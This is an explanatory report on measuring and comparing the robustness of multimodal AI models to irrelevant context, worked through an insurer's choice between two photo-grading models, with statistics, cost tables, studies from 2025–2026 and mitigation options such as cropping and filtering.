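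The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with more natural context, including random webpages and a history of 20 other questions with the model's answers. The question history produced the highest INS on both benchmarks. If the insurer's claims system handles one customer after another in the same conversation, it builds up a similar history, so the insurer should include that condition in its tests.

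Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the low setting made it much steadier and removed most of its gap with GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high did not reduce WTD further in either model. Asking the older GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its WTD on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Accuracy also rose in these models, so the effect of reasoning on robustness alone is hard to isolate.

Training can improve accuracy while reducing robustness, or the reverse. The researchers compared downloadable models before and after the final training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using the older MMLU benchmark and 1,000 tokens of context.

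| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | WTD before | WTD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% | 78.5% | 24.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.5% | 73.8% | 13.7 | 21.3 |

Olmo 3's makers publish versions from every stage of training. Across these versions, instability rose sharply when the model was trained on example answers, while accuracy hardly changed. For Gemma, the changes before and after final training had a correlation of only 0.01. A supplier's update could therefore shift the risk to different claims even if accuracy stays the same, and old test results would not show which ones.

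### Models that are nearly always wrong

A model that gets few answers right has few to lose, so it can score well on measures of robustness. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 had an INS of 1.0 and a WTD of 5.4, better than most scores in the study, but its accuracy was 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues call this a floor effect and warn against reading it as robustness.

Accuracy sets a limit on the tail score:

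highest possible WTD = accuracy / share of questions in the tail (at most 1)

For GPT-4.1 on that exam, the limit is 3.8 / 10 = 0.38, or 38 points. A model would reach it only if all its correct answers fell in the worst tenth and all became wrong. INS has more room to rise in principle, because wrong answers could become right, but random text rarely gives a model knowledge it lacks.

The same thing could happen with very dark photos. If Model A grades 5% of them correctly and Model B 60%, Model A will probably look steadier. The insurer should report accuracy next to every INS and WTD score, and compare the two models on photos that both usually grade correctly. It has to use separate runs to choose those photos. If the same runs also serve as the baseline, some of the baseline's correct answers will be lucky, and accuracy will fall in the second half of the test even without a distractor.

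### From text to images

Zhang and colleagues used only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which also has questions with pictures, so the insurer can't use their figures to estimate how far Model A's damage grades would move. Gibberish such as "grfogdm" also has no obvious visual counterpart. It can't be mistaken for anything, whereas a model could plausibly grade a wrecked van by mistake.

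The scoring method works unchanged for multimodal models, because it requires only a list of right and wrong answers. Gains and losses can also cancel out with images, as the flip rates in the previous section showed. Nobody seems to have published noise-corrected INS and WTD scores for current multimodal models, so an insurer would have to compute its own.

Image tests need the noise correction. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 video clips in eight set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the label changed between runs on 16.3% to 37.2% of the clips, although the videos were unchanged. The sample is small and the clips are unusually borderline cases, but a tester who had added a distractor in the second run might have blamed it for all of the changes.

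A paired test on charts gives a better idea of how much noise to expect. *Chartographer* (2026) tested five GPT models on original charts and ten altered versions of each. In 321 cases, a model was right on the original and wrong on at least one altered version. The researchers then ran the full test twice more, and only 216 of those failures (67.3%) appeared in all three runs. Average accuracy, however, was lower on the altered charts in every run. A single run was therefore enough to show that the alterations reduced average accuracy, but not to identify every chart affected.

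The noise also differs a lot between models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow paths in images, three times each. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 for Kimi K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, so the insurer needs a separate noise floor for each model it tests. High agreement can come partly from repeated mistakes. When GLM-4.6V failed twice on the same image, it gave the same wrong answer 74.3% of the time.

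### Sampling error in a paired test

In the test with the van, Model A had 40 losses and 38 gains in 1,000 photos, a change of −0.2 points. The standard error of that change is:

standard error = √[(losses + gains) / n − ((gains − losses) / n)²] / √n

= √(0.078 − 0.000004) / √1,000 = 0.88 points

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −1.9 to +1.5 points, so the van might lower accuracy or raise it. About 50 of the 78 changed outcomes would have to be losses before the insurer could be confident that the van lowers accuracy overall.

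Pairing makes this estimate more precise. If the insurer had used 1,000 photos with vans and 1,000 different photos without them, the standard error would have been 1.22 points, because one set might contain easier cars.

The share of outcomes that changed, 7.8%, has a confidence interval of 6.1% to 9.5%. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 outcomes also change between two runs without the van. The excess is then 1.8 points, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to +4.0, so the van may have had no effect. The insurer's requirements allow irrelevant context to change up to 1% of grades. If the model is this noisy, one run each on 1,000 photos can't show whether it meets that limit.

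Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each question several times reduces only prediction noise. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points before an unpaired test could detect the difference. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

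The same reasoning applies to the van. Of the 0.078 in the formula, about 0.060 comes from run-to-run variation, if the photos with vans are as noisy as those without. Five runs per copy reduce that part to 0.012 and leave the other 0.018 unchanged, so the standard error falls from 0.88 to √(0.030 / 1,000) = 0.55 points. Using 5,000 photos once each takes the same number of calls and lowers the standard error further, to 0.39 points, but someone has to edit and check 4,000 more photos.

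### Repeats for a tail score

For estimating the average change, new photos are at least as useful as repeated runs on the same photos. INS and WTD need repeated runs, because a tester can't tell from a single run whether the van affects the model's answer or the photo is difficult for the model anyway.

A model that is right 90% of the time on every photo, whatever the background, has a true WTD of zero. For this model, the table shows the score that chance alone would produce for the worst tenth, and the number of calls for 300 photos with and without one distractor.

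| Runs per copy | WTD from chance alone | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 points | 600 |
| 5 | 31 points | 3,000 |
| 20 | 17 points | 12,000 |
| 80 | 8 points | 48,000 |
| 320 | 4 points | 192,000 |

Beyond the first few runs, halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Most real models would have less noise than this because they always grade some photos correctly, and those photos add none. In the text study, floors on MMLU-Pro with 20 runs were between 8.2 and 14.0 points.

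Subtracting the floor removes the average error but leaves some uncertainty, partly because the tail contains few questions. On GPQA, the worst tenth was only 19 questions, and Mistral Large 3's uncorrected WTD of 65.3 points had a confidence interval of 49.1 to 79.1. With 300 photos and 20 runs, the insurer could distinguish a WTD of 10 from one of 47, but probably not 20 from 26. Zhang and colleagues list the cost of repeated sampling as a problem for future work.

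The insurer can save calls by running the test in two stages. It first runs all 300 photos five times per copy, which takes 3,000 calls, and picks the 30 with the largest losses. It then discards those results and runs the 30 photos another 40 times per copy, which takes 2,400 calls. The second stage gives a fair estimate of the losses on those photos, for the same reason that splitting the runs in half does. This estimate will tend to understate the losses on the 30 worst photos, because the first stage will miss some of them. The two stages take 5,400 calls in total, less than half the 12,000 needed to run every photo 20 times per copy.

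### Credit only when every run is right

A simpler way to use repeated runs is to give credit for a question only if the model is right every time. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, does this with 161 scientific images, such as gels and plasmid maps, and has each model attempt every task three times. The first results appeared in November 2026.

| Model | Right at least once in three | Right all three times |
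|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 75% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 75% | 45% |

GPT-6 Astra repeated its success on about five in six of the tasks it had solved at least once, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on only three in five, though the two would look equal if one success were enough. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra had 101, and the difference is too small to mean much.

The two models would probably have scored differently on ordinary accuracy too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was right once or twice on about 30% of the tasks, so its average single-run accuracy must be between about 55% and 65%. The range for GPT-6 Astra is about 67% to 71%. The 18-point gap in the all-runs score is therefore partly a difference in accuracy. To measure consistency alone, a buyer can divide the number of tasks a model always gets right by the number it gets right at least once.

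The models in VIALS-AA could run code to crop and enlarge the images. The original benchmark, described in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), also tests models without tools. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right on 26.5% of single attempts, and no model got more than 17% of the tasks right on all three attempts. An insurer that sends each photo to a model once, without tools, is closer to these conditions, although the models are older and car doors are easier to interpret than gels.

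All-runs scores fall as the number of runs grows, so they are comparable only when the number of runs is the same. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, asked eleven models to complete 45 audit documents eight times each. The best model passed 69.2% of single attempts, but passed only 20 of the 45 tasks (44.4%) on all eight. With the same 69.2% chance on every task, it would have passed about 5% of them all eight times, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

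This way of scoring is still unusual. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* generally uses accuracy on a single attempt for its other tests.

The insurer can also test the effect of irrelevant context by running each photo three times with the van and three times without it, and counting the photo as correct only if all six grades are right.

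## Choosing a model with more than one score

The insurer can now have half a dozen scores for each model, and the same model may not do best on all of them. Before it pays for all these tests, it should ask whether robustness scores add any information beyond accuracy. If the more accurate model were always the more robust one, the insurer would only need to measure accuracy on its own claims.

### Whether robustness follows accuracy

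Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness mostly comes with accuracy. They gave nine downloadable language models 100 questions from each of six text datasets, ranging from the tone of film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the temperature and whether the prompt contained random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed, right or wrong.

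Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where the models scored 95% to 97%, all 24 answers agreed on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If the errors had been independent, all 24 would have agreed on only 33% to 54%. The researchers conclude that measuring robustness separately may deserve less effort, because robustness will improve as models master each task.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reported that, for a wide range of models and datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose almost linearly with accuracy on familiar data. If this always held, a buyer could rank models by ordinary accuracy and expect the same order in use, even if every model did worse there. But *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can break or even reverse this relationship.

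The 92.4% is of limited use to a buyer because it pools easy and hard tasks, whereas the insurer is comparing two models on one task. In the published scores, the choice of dataset accounts for about 87% of the variation in accuracy, so most of the relationship arises because models answer easy questions more steadily than hard ones. Zhou and colleagues' correlation of −0.90 between accuracy and losses from misleading captions has the same limitation, since it pools different subjects and types of input.

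Models with similar accuracy on the same task can differ considerably in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalysed a benchmark of questions about tables. On one of its datasets, Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku had accuracies of 86% and 85%, but their robustness scores were 0.75 and 0.61. On another, the model with the highest robustness score, 0.63, answered only 4% of the questions correctly.

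The study covers only text, minor prompt changes and downloadable models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine multimodal models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general benchmark, and repeated the test with 133 alterations to the images, such as blur, rotation and resizing. An alteration counts as a severe failure if it lowers a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its normal level.

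| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Largest drop (points) | Severe failures out of 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 | 5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 31.7 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 5 |

InternVL3.5-8B is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-VL-4B but has twice as many severe failures. Across all nine models, accuracy explains only about half of the variation in severe failures (a correlation of −0.70, calculated from the published scores). On MMMU-Pro, where the models got only 31% to 42% right, the correlation is weak and positive (+0.27), perhaps because models with few right answers have few to lose.

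These alterations often damage the evidence itself, so the results don't measure sensitivity to clutter. The models' ranking also depends on which score is used. Molmo2-8B's worst drop was larger than Qwen3-VL-4B's, but under mild alterations it lost at most 6.3 points, compared with 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Small changes to a prompt can also reorder models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues made harmless changes to text prompts, such as adding typos or extra quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking of six downloadable models in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption, because even two nearly tied models swapping places counts as a new ranking. Under changes such as extra spaces around punctuation, the correlation between the old and new rankings was about 0.9, roughly what one or two swaps between neighbours would produce. With added quotation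 marks or line breaks, it fell to between 0.63 and 0.73, a substantial reshuffle. The researchers ran each test only once, so some of the swaps may be noise.

Both sides seem to be right about different comparisons. Accuracy is a good guide to which tasks models in general will be robust on, and when one model is far more accurate than another, further comparison is usually unnecessary. But accuracy is a poor guide to which of two closely matched models will be more robust to a particular change. The insurer's two models are only two points apart and well below a perfect score, so the insurer has good reason to test them on cluttered inputs.

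### Whether the scores predict success in use

A robustness score that differs from accuracy is still useless if customers never notice the difference. Patel and colleagues seem to offer the only direct evidence on this for the scores explained so far. They used PCRI to help choose a model for a product in a closed beta launch with over 300 users. They report that users consistently preferred models with scores near zero, and found them more reliable and consistent, than models with negative scores, even when accuracy was similar. They call PCRI "predictive of real deployment success".

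The account takes up one paragraph of an appendix and contains no results. The paper's conclusion describes the user experience as "measurably better" without giving a measurement. The paper doesn't report how many models were compared, what their PCRI and accuracy scores were, or how many users preferred each one. It also doesn't explain whether each user tried several models or whether the company assigned models at random. Users might have preferred a model for its speed or tone. If PCRI guided the selection, it is unclear how many models with clearly negative scores the users tried. The dataset is private, so nobody outside the company can check the account.

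The launch had enough users to reveal even a modest preference, since chance alone will rarely produce a split more uneven than 56 to 44 when 300 people each compare two models. But the claim is that PCRI predicts which models succeed, so the number of models matters more than the number of users. A preference among 300 people for one model over another is a single observation about PCRI. PCRI also rises with accuracy, so "similar" accuracy would have to mean very close.

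A convincing study would score perhaps a dozen models in advance, assign customers to them at random and count the errors that reach those customers. It would then check whether the robustness score predicts errors better than accuracy alone. No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for multimodal models.

The closest evidence is about individual answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) made tiny changes to images and questions, such as shifting a picture by a few pixels, and a substantial share of answers changed, even from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also used the stability of small downloadable models' answers to predict, with high precision, whether a large commercial model would be correct on the same image and question. This could help an insurer decide which claims to send to a person, but it doesn't show that the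 more stable of two models will do better in use.

A published robustness score is therefore weak evidence for deciding which model to buy. The insurer's own tests are better evidence because they count errors on the kind of photo its customers send.

### Requirements first, then cost

The insurer should first reject any model that clearly misses one of the minimum requirements it set from its tolerable error rates. With 300 pairs and the limit of 1% on changed grades, a model with ten changes fails, because its true rate is very probably above 1.6%. With two changes the result is inconclusive, because the true rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 2.4%, and the insurer needs to test more pairs before it decides.

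The limits should apply separately to each common type of input. A model can have a good average over all photos and still do badly on cluttered ones, and customers can't be expected to clear the scene before taking a photo.

Among the models that pass, the insurer then compares expected costs:

expected cost per claim = model fee + cost of checks + sum of (share of photos of each type × error rate on that type × cost of the error)

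This formula leaves out diagnostic scores such as flip rates, INS and WTD. If clutter causes more wrong grades, the error rates already include them, so a penalty for instability would count them twice. The diagnostic scores are for finding out why one model makes more errors than another and deciding what to test next. They can also settle a near tie, because a steadier model is easier to supervise.

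### The insurer's choice

Suppose the insurer tests both models on clean photos from its own claims and on cluttered copies of the same photos. About 40% of the photos in its archive are cluttered, so 10,000 claims would include about 4,000 cluttered photos.

| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, cluttered | Errors in 6,000 clean | Errors in 4,000 cluttered | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 84% | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
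| Model B | 92% | 90% | 480 | 400 | 880 |

Model A is more accurate on clean photos, but Model B would make 120 fewer errors overall. The result depends on c, the share of photos that are cluttered. Model A's error rate is 6% + 10% × c, and Model B's is 8% + 2% × c. The two rates are equal when c is 25%, and Model B's is lower above that. If 40% of a random sample of 500 archive claims are cluttered, the true share is probably between 36% and 44%, and Model B is better throughout that range.

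The insurer also needs to know what kinds of errors these are. For simplicity, this example assumes that every wrong grade is either too low, which costs £100, or a "replace" for lesser damage, which costs £400.

| Wrong grades in 10,000 claims | A, clean | A, cluttered | B, clean | B, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "replace" | 60 | 240 | 80 | 100 |
| Too low | 300 | 400 | 400 | 300 |

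Neither model comes close to meeting the insurer's limits on its own. Suppose a person checks every "replace" grade and catches 90% of the wrong ones, while software compares the other grades with the garage's estimate and catches 75% of those that are too low. The table shows the remaining errors as a share of photos of each type.

| | Limit | A, clean | A, cluttered | B, clean | B, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
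| Wrong "replace" | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| Too low | 2% | 1.25% | 2.50% | 1.67% | 1.88% |

Model A would meet both limits when averaged over all claims, at 0.30% and 1.75%, but it exceeds both on cluttered photos. It also exceeds the 1% limit on grades that change with irrelevant context. Clutter raises its remaining errors from 1.35% to 3.10%, so at least 1.75% of its final grades changed. Model B's remaining errors rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. The insurer should still count the changes pair by pair before signing a contract, because Model B could fail that count.

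Model B is therefore the only candidate left, but the insurer can still compare costs to see whether Model A's lower fee would justify relaxing its limits. Suppose Model A costs 4p per claim, Model B costs 10p, and each check by a person costs £3.

| Cost per 10,000 claims | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "replace" grades that get through | £12,000 | £7,200 |
| Low grades that get through | £17,500 | £17,500 |
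| Checking wrong "replace" grades | £900 | £540 |
| Model fees | £400 | £1,000 |
| Total | £30,800 | £26,240 |

The table leaves out the costs of checking correct "replace" grades and of handling low grades that the software catches, which should be about the same for both models. Model B saves £4,560, or about £18,000 a year for an insurer with 40,000 claims. Model B would cost less overall even if Model A were free. With these prices and error costs, Model B becomes cheaper once 23% of photos are cluttered, close to the 25% found by counting errors alone.

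The test has to be large enough to support this. With 300 claims, Model B's overall advantage of 1.2 points has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, and establishing that advantage would take more than 2,000 claims. The difference in how clutter affects the two models is easier to detect. Model A loses 10 points and Model B loses 2, and 300 pairs are just enough to show that such a difference is unlikely to be chance. The insurer may therefore learn which model is more sensitive to clutter well before it can be sure which is cheaper.

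Diagnostic scores also help the insurer decide what to test next. Clutter raises Model A's rate of wrong "replace" grades from 1% to 6%, which suggests that it sometimes grades the wrecked van instead of the customer's car. The control photos with an undamaged van can test this. If Model A goes wrong only when the van is wrecked, lookalikes are the problem. If it goes wrong with either van, any large object may distract it, and the insurer should test hedges and bins as well. Computing INS and WTD for each distractor would show whether the losses are spread across many kinds of claim or concentrated in a few.

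The insurer could also use Model A for clean photos and Model B for cluttered ones, which would cut the errors to 760. It would then need contracts with two suppliers and a dependable way to sort the photos, so this makes more sense for a company with millions of images than for one with 40,000 claims.

### The trouble with one weighted total

Purchasing teams often prefer a single combined score. Suppose the insurer takes a weighted average of accuracy on clean photos and robustness, calculated as accuracy on cluttered photos divided by accuracy on clean ones. Model A scores 94% on accuracy and 89% on robustness, and Model B scores 92% and 98%. Model B wins unless accuracy gets more than about 82% of the weight. Nothing in the insurer's business determines whether that weight should be 70% or 85%, so the choice of model depends on an arbitrary number.

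Expected cost is a weighted total too, but the insurer can measure the weights, taking the share of cluttered photos from the archive and the cost of a wrong grade from past claims. Anyone who disputes the result has to dispute one of those figures.

A total also lets strength in one area make up for a severe weakness in another. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its performance under some changes to its instructions but only 0.4% when the instruction contained a distractor. Several other models kept more than 60% under the same distractor. *LIBERO-MOR* also found that models with similar overall robustness scores can have different weaknesses. The insurer should therefore keep its limits separate, as Rabanser and colleagues do with safety. They also point out that not every dimension of reliability is desirable in every job.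 Consistency is useful in a claims system but unwanted in a brainstorming tool, so a general-purpose total can raise a model's score for behavior that makes it less suited to the job.

### Ten models in a South African hospital

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these decisions with real data from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The researchers gave ten commercial models patient records containing clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases. The researchers had chosen just over half of these cases because the models disagreed with the ward doctors. Three AI models then compared each reply with the specialists' diagnosis and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales, including patient safety.

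The study reports two weighted totals. One gives 30% each to diagnosis, clinical reasoning and safety, and 10% to the list of alternative diagnoses. The other leaves out reasoning, which the ward doctors had not written down, and gives 40% to diagnosis, 40% to safety and 20% to alternatives. The table shows both totals for seven of the models. Its last column shows the number of cases answered minus the number of low-safety replies.

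| | Total with reasoning | Total without reasoning | Low-safety replies | Cases answered | Answered, not low-safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.41 | 3.35 | 10% | 288 | 259 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.32 | 3.22 | 11% | 298 | 265 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 3.24 | 10% | 300 | 271 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 11% | 197 | 175 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.19 | 10% | 287 | 259 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.01 | 2.93 | 16% | 288 | 241 |
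| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.92 | 2.87 | 18% | 195 | 160 |
| Ward doctors | – | 2.50 | 22% | 300 | 235 |

The change of weights is enough to swap the ranks of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A bigger problem is that neither total penalises missing replies. The Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request, and many cases with CT or MRI scans had more, so these models answered only about 65% of the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is level with GPT-5 Mini on the totals, but a hospital that first required answers to 95% of cases would rule out both Claude models, however good their replies. If the seven models are ranked by the number of cases with an acceptable reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first and GPT-5.1 joint third. The image limits date from late 2025 and may have changed, so a buyer would need to check the current ones.

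Cost varied far more than quality. The most expensive model cost about 50 times as much per case as the cheapest. GPT-5 Mini cost about $0.02 per case and scored within 5% of GPT-5.1, which cost roughly $0.15. Their low-safety rates were the same. If a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000, GPT-5.1 would be worth the extra $0.13 per case if it prevented one more mistake in about 7,700 cases. The study is too small to show whether it does, but the price difference is so small that it is a poor reason for a hospital to choose one of these models over the other unless money is very short.

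The low-safety rates are also hard to use as a minimum requirement. The AI judges were about a point stricter than the specialists, and when the researchers adjusted the ratings to match the specialists' and set a new threshold, the rates fell from 10–18% to at most 2%. A 5% limit would therefore reject every model before the adjustment and accept every model after it. The paper also describes the rates inconsistently, as low safety ratings in the text and as low weighted totals in the caption of the results table. Some of the apparent failures may be the specialists' mistakes, because when senior doctors reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases, most of the models came closer to the senior doctors' diagnoses than the original specialists had.

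In the study, a mistake by the researchers provided a small, unplanned test of robustness. They first sent the radiology reports as images too small to read, then noticed and repeated the run. Four models scored almost the same with readable reports, but their scores had dropped by very different amounts when the reports were unreadable.

| | Readable reports | Unreadable reports | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
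| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.05 | 0.21 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 0.15 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro went from first to fifth among the seven models in this comparison. Missing evidence is a different problem from irrelevant context, but the result supports the idea that models with nearly equal quality scores can respond very differently to a change in the input. The evidence comes from past records at one hospital, and no patient was treated on a model's advice.

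### When suppliers aim for the score

Once buyers start asking for a robustness score, suppliers have a reason to improve the score by any means available. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability metrics without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. The scores in use here are all open to this:

- **PCRI:** A supplier could train its model to decline questions about cropped images. If a model scores 90% on whole photos and 97% on the best patches, its PCRI is −0.08. If refusals lower the patch score to 90%, PCRI rises to a perfect-looking zero, although the model handles clutter no better and has become less useful to a customer who sends a close-up.
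- **Consistency over repeated runs:** A supplier could store each reply and return it whenever the same question arrives. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, while a photo cropped by one pixel might still get a different grade.
- **Flip rates:** Training on published distractors can teach a model to ignore those particular objects or sentences without making it better at ignoring others.

Selective reporting is easier still. PCRI on 15 benchmarks with two grid sizes gives 30 scores, and a brochure needs only one.

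Patel and colleagues suggest that a company comparing versions of a model could use PCRI as a "go/no-go" signal, though they also advise using it alongside other robustness measures. Using it this way would tempt suppliers to tune their models to the score. The insurer can protect itself by keeping its test pairs private and making some new ones for each purchase, with distractors it hasn't used before. It should also vary repeated photos very slightly so that stored replies don't help. If a supplier advertises a better robustness score for a new version, the insurer can run both versions on past claims with naturally cluttered photos and count the wrong grades.

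## Reducing sensitivity and checking the system in use

The insurer has chosen Model B, which grades 92% of clean photos correctly and 90% of cluttered ones. To close that gap, it can change the photo, the prompt, the number of runs or the model. Most of these changes have also made some models worse in tests, and with only two points to gain, the insurer could easily lower accuracy by more than that.

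### Cropping and zooming

Cropping the photo removes the wrecked van and enlarges the door. The insurer can crop the photo before the model receives it, or use a system that crops it partway through. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system of the second kind. The model first answers from the whole image. If the average probability of its answer tokens is below a threshold, the system uses the model's attention to find the relevant region, then gives the model the question again with both the crop and the full image.

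Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small downloadable model, gained 10.5 points on V\*-Bench and 11.1 on HR-Bench 8K, which test small details in large images. It gained less than 2 points on two benchmarks of ordinary pictures.

Cropping can also turn a right answer wrong. Asked what is prohibited on a street, the model correctly answered "speeding" from the whole picture, but answered "slow down" when it also received a crop of a "SLOW DOWN" sign. On AOKVQA, the benchmark that includes this question, cropping every image gave 72.0% accuracy, while cropping only the uncertain cases gave 73.1% in half the time. But the researchers had tuned the uncertainty threshold on AOKVQA. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was 72.1%, hardly better than cropping every image.

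*Learning to Look Again* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Cropping every image helped with reading text but removed context needed to answer questions about the whole image. A tight crop of a car door, for example, may not show whether it is a front or rear door.

As with PCRI's patches, a crop may help by adding detail rather than by removing clutter. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that enlarging pixels the model already had fixed 47% to 73% of the errors that zooming could fix, even when the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original. For text, the benefit levelled off at four times magnification, and magnifying further did harm.

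The contents of the crop may not matter. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) tested DeepEyes, a model trained to crop images as it works, on questions it got right only when it cropped. When the researchers replaced the crops with noise, the model still answered most of these questions correctly.

Automatic crops often miss the target altogether. *InCue* (2026) compared four ways of placing a crop on V\*-Bench. With a window half the size of the image, the best method included the target for 83.2% of questions and the worst for 68.1%. If the crop replaces the photo and h is the share of crops that contain the door:

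accuracy = h × accuracy on good crops + (1 − h) × accuracy on bad crops

Suppose Model B grades 92% of crops correctly when they include the door and guesses right on 30% when they don't. If 83.2% of crops include the door, its accuracy would be 82%, well below the 90% it already gets on whole cluttered photos. To match that 90%, about 97% of crops would have to include the door. Sending the whole photo along with the crop limits the loss in accuracy, but it also shows the model the van again and costs more.

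A better option is to ask the customer to tap the damaged panel, and then draw a box around it. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tested models on crowded scenes with an average of 48 others of the same kind around each target. Cropping around the target's known position raised the average accuracy of 13 models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%. In a separate test, marking the target in the image instead of describing it in words added about 15.5 points. Unlike cropping, a box keeps the rest of the car in view.

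### Filtering pages and images

A filter scores each page or image for relevance and passes only the highest-scoring few to the model. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Back to the Question* why removing irrelevant images can work better than telling a model to ignore them. They took 9,052 questions that each needed one image and added up to five irrelevant ones. Adding five lowered the accuracy of three small downloadable models by an average of 13.3 points. Adding five black images of the same size instead lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from the irrelevant images' content.

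One of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. When the model picked the right image itself and the researchers removed the others, its accuracy recovered fully.

The researchers traced much of the harm to how the model processes the question. In the middle layers, the question tokens take in information from the irrelevant images, and the answer then draws on those tokens. Blocking this route corrected 47% of the errors the added images had caused, but introduced errors in 5% of the answers that had stayed right. A company that rents its model can't make this change, but it can control which images it sends to the model.

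The filter has to be accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right image from among five irrelevant ones at least 81% of the time on every benchmark, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B did so only 26% to 34% of the time. *Towards Mixed-Modal Retrieval for Universal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that answers were more accurate when more of the retrieved documents were the correct ones.

Models sometimes answer more accurately without retrieval. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that images from a web search caused some errors that the model wouldn't have made with the original image alone. A small classifier that decided when to use the search results improved accuracy on three datasets.

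If a filter drops the page with the accident date in 1% of the insurer's claims and the model gives a wrong date each time, these errors alone use up the whole 0.1% limit, even with the form check. The insurer should remove only pages it can identify with certainty, such as standard policy terms, and let the model answer "no date found".

### Instructions to ignore clutter

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bae and colleagues told four reasoning models to identify the main object first and then reason only from its visual features. Accuracy on their cluttered photos rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds against misleading backgrounds, it rose by 1.8 to 4.0 points.

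An instruction like this is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add, but the gains are small. It could also do harm by making the model ignore a letter that contains the accident date. The earlier tests with irrelevant captions showed that a short introductory phrase can change many answers, so the insurer should test a new instruction as carefully as a new model.

### More reasoning and repeated runs

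A little reasoning made models steadier in the text tests described earlier, but the results with images are less encouraging. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, mostly from mathematics and exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with distractor | Loss (points) |
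|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

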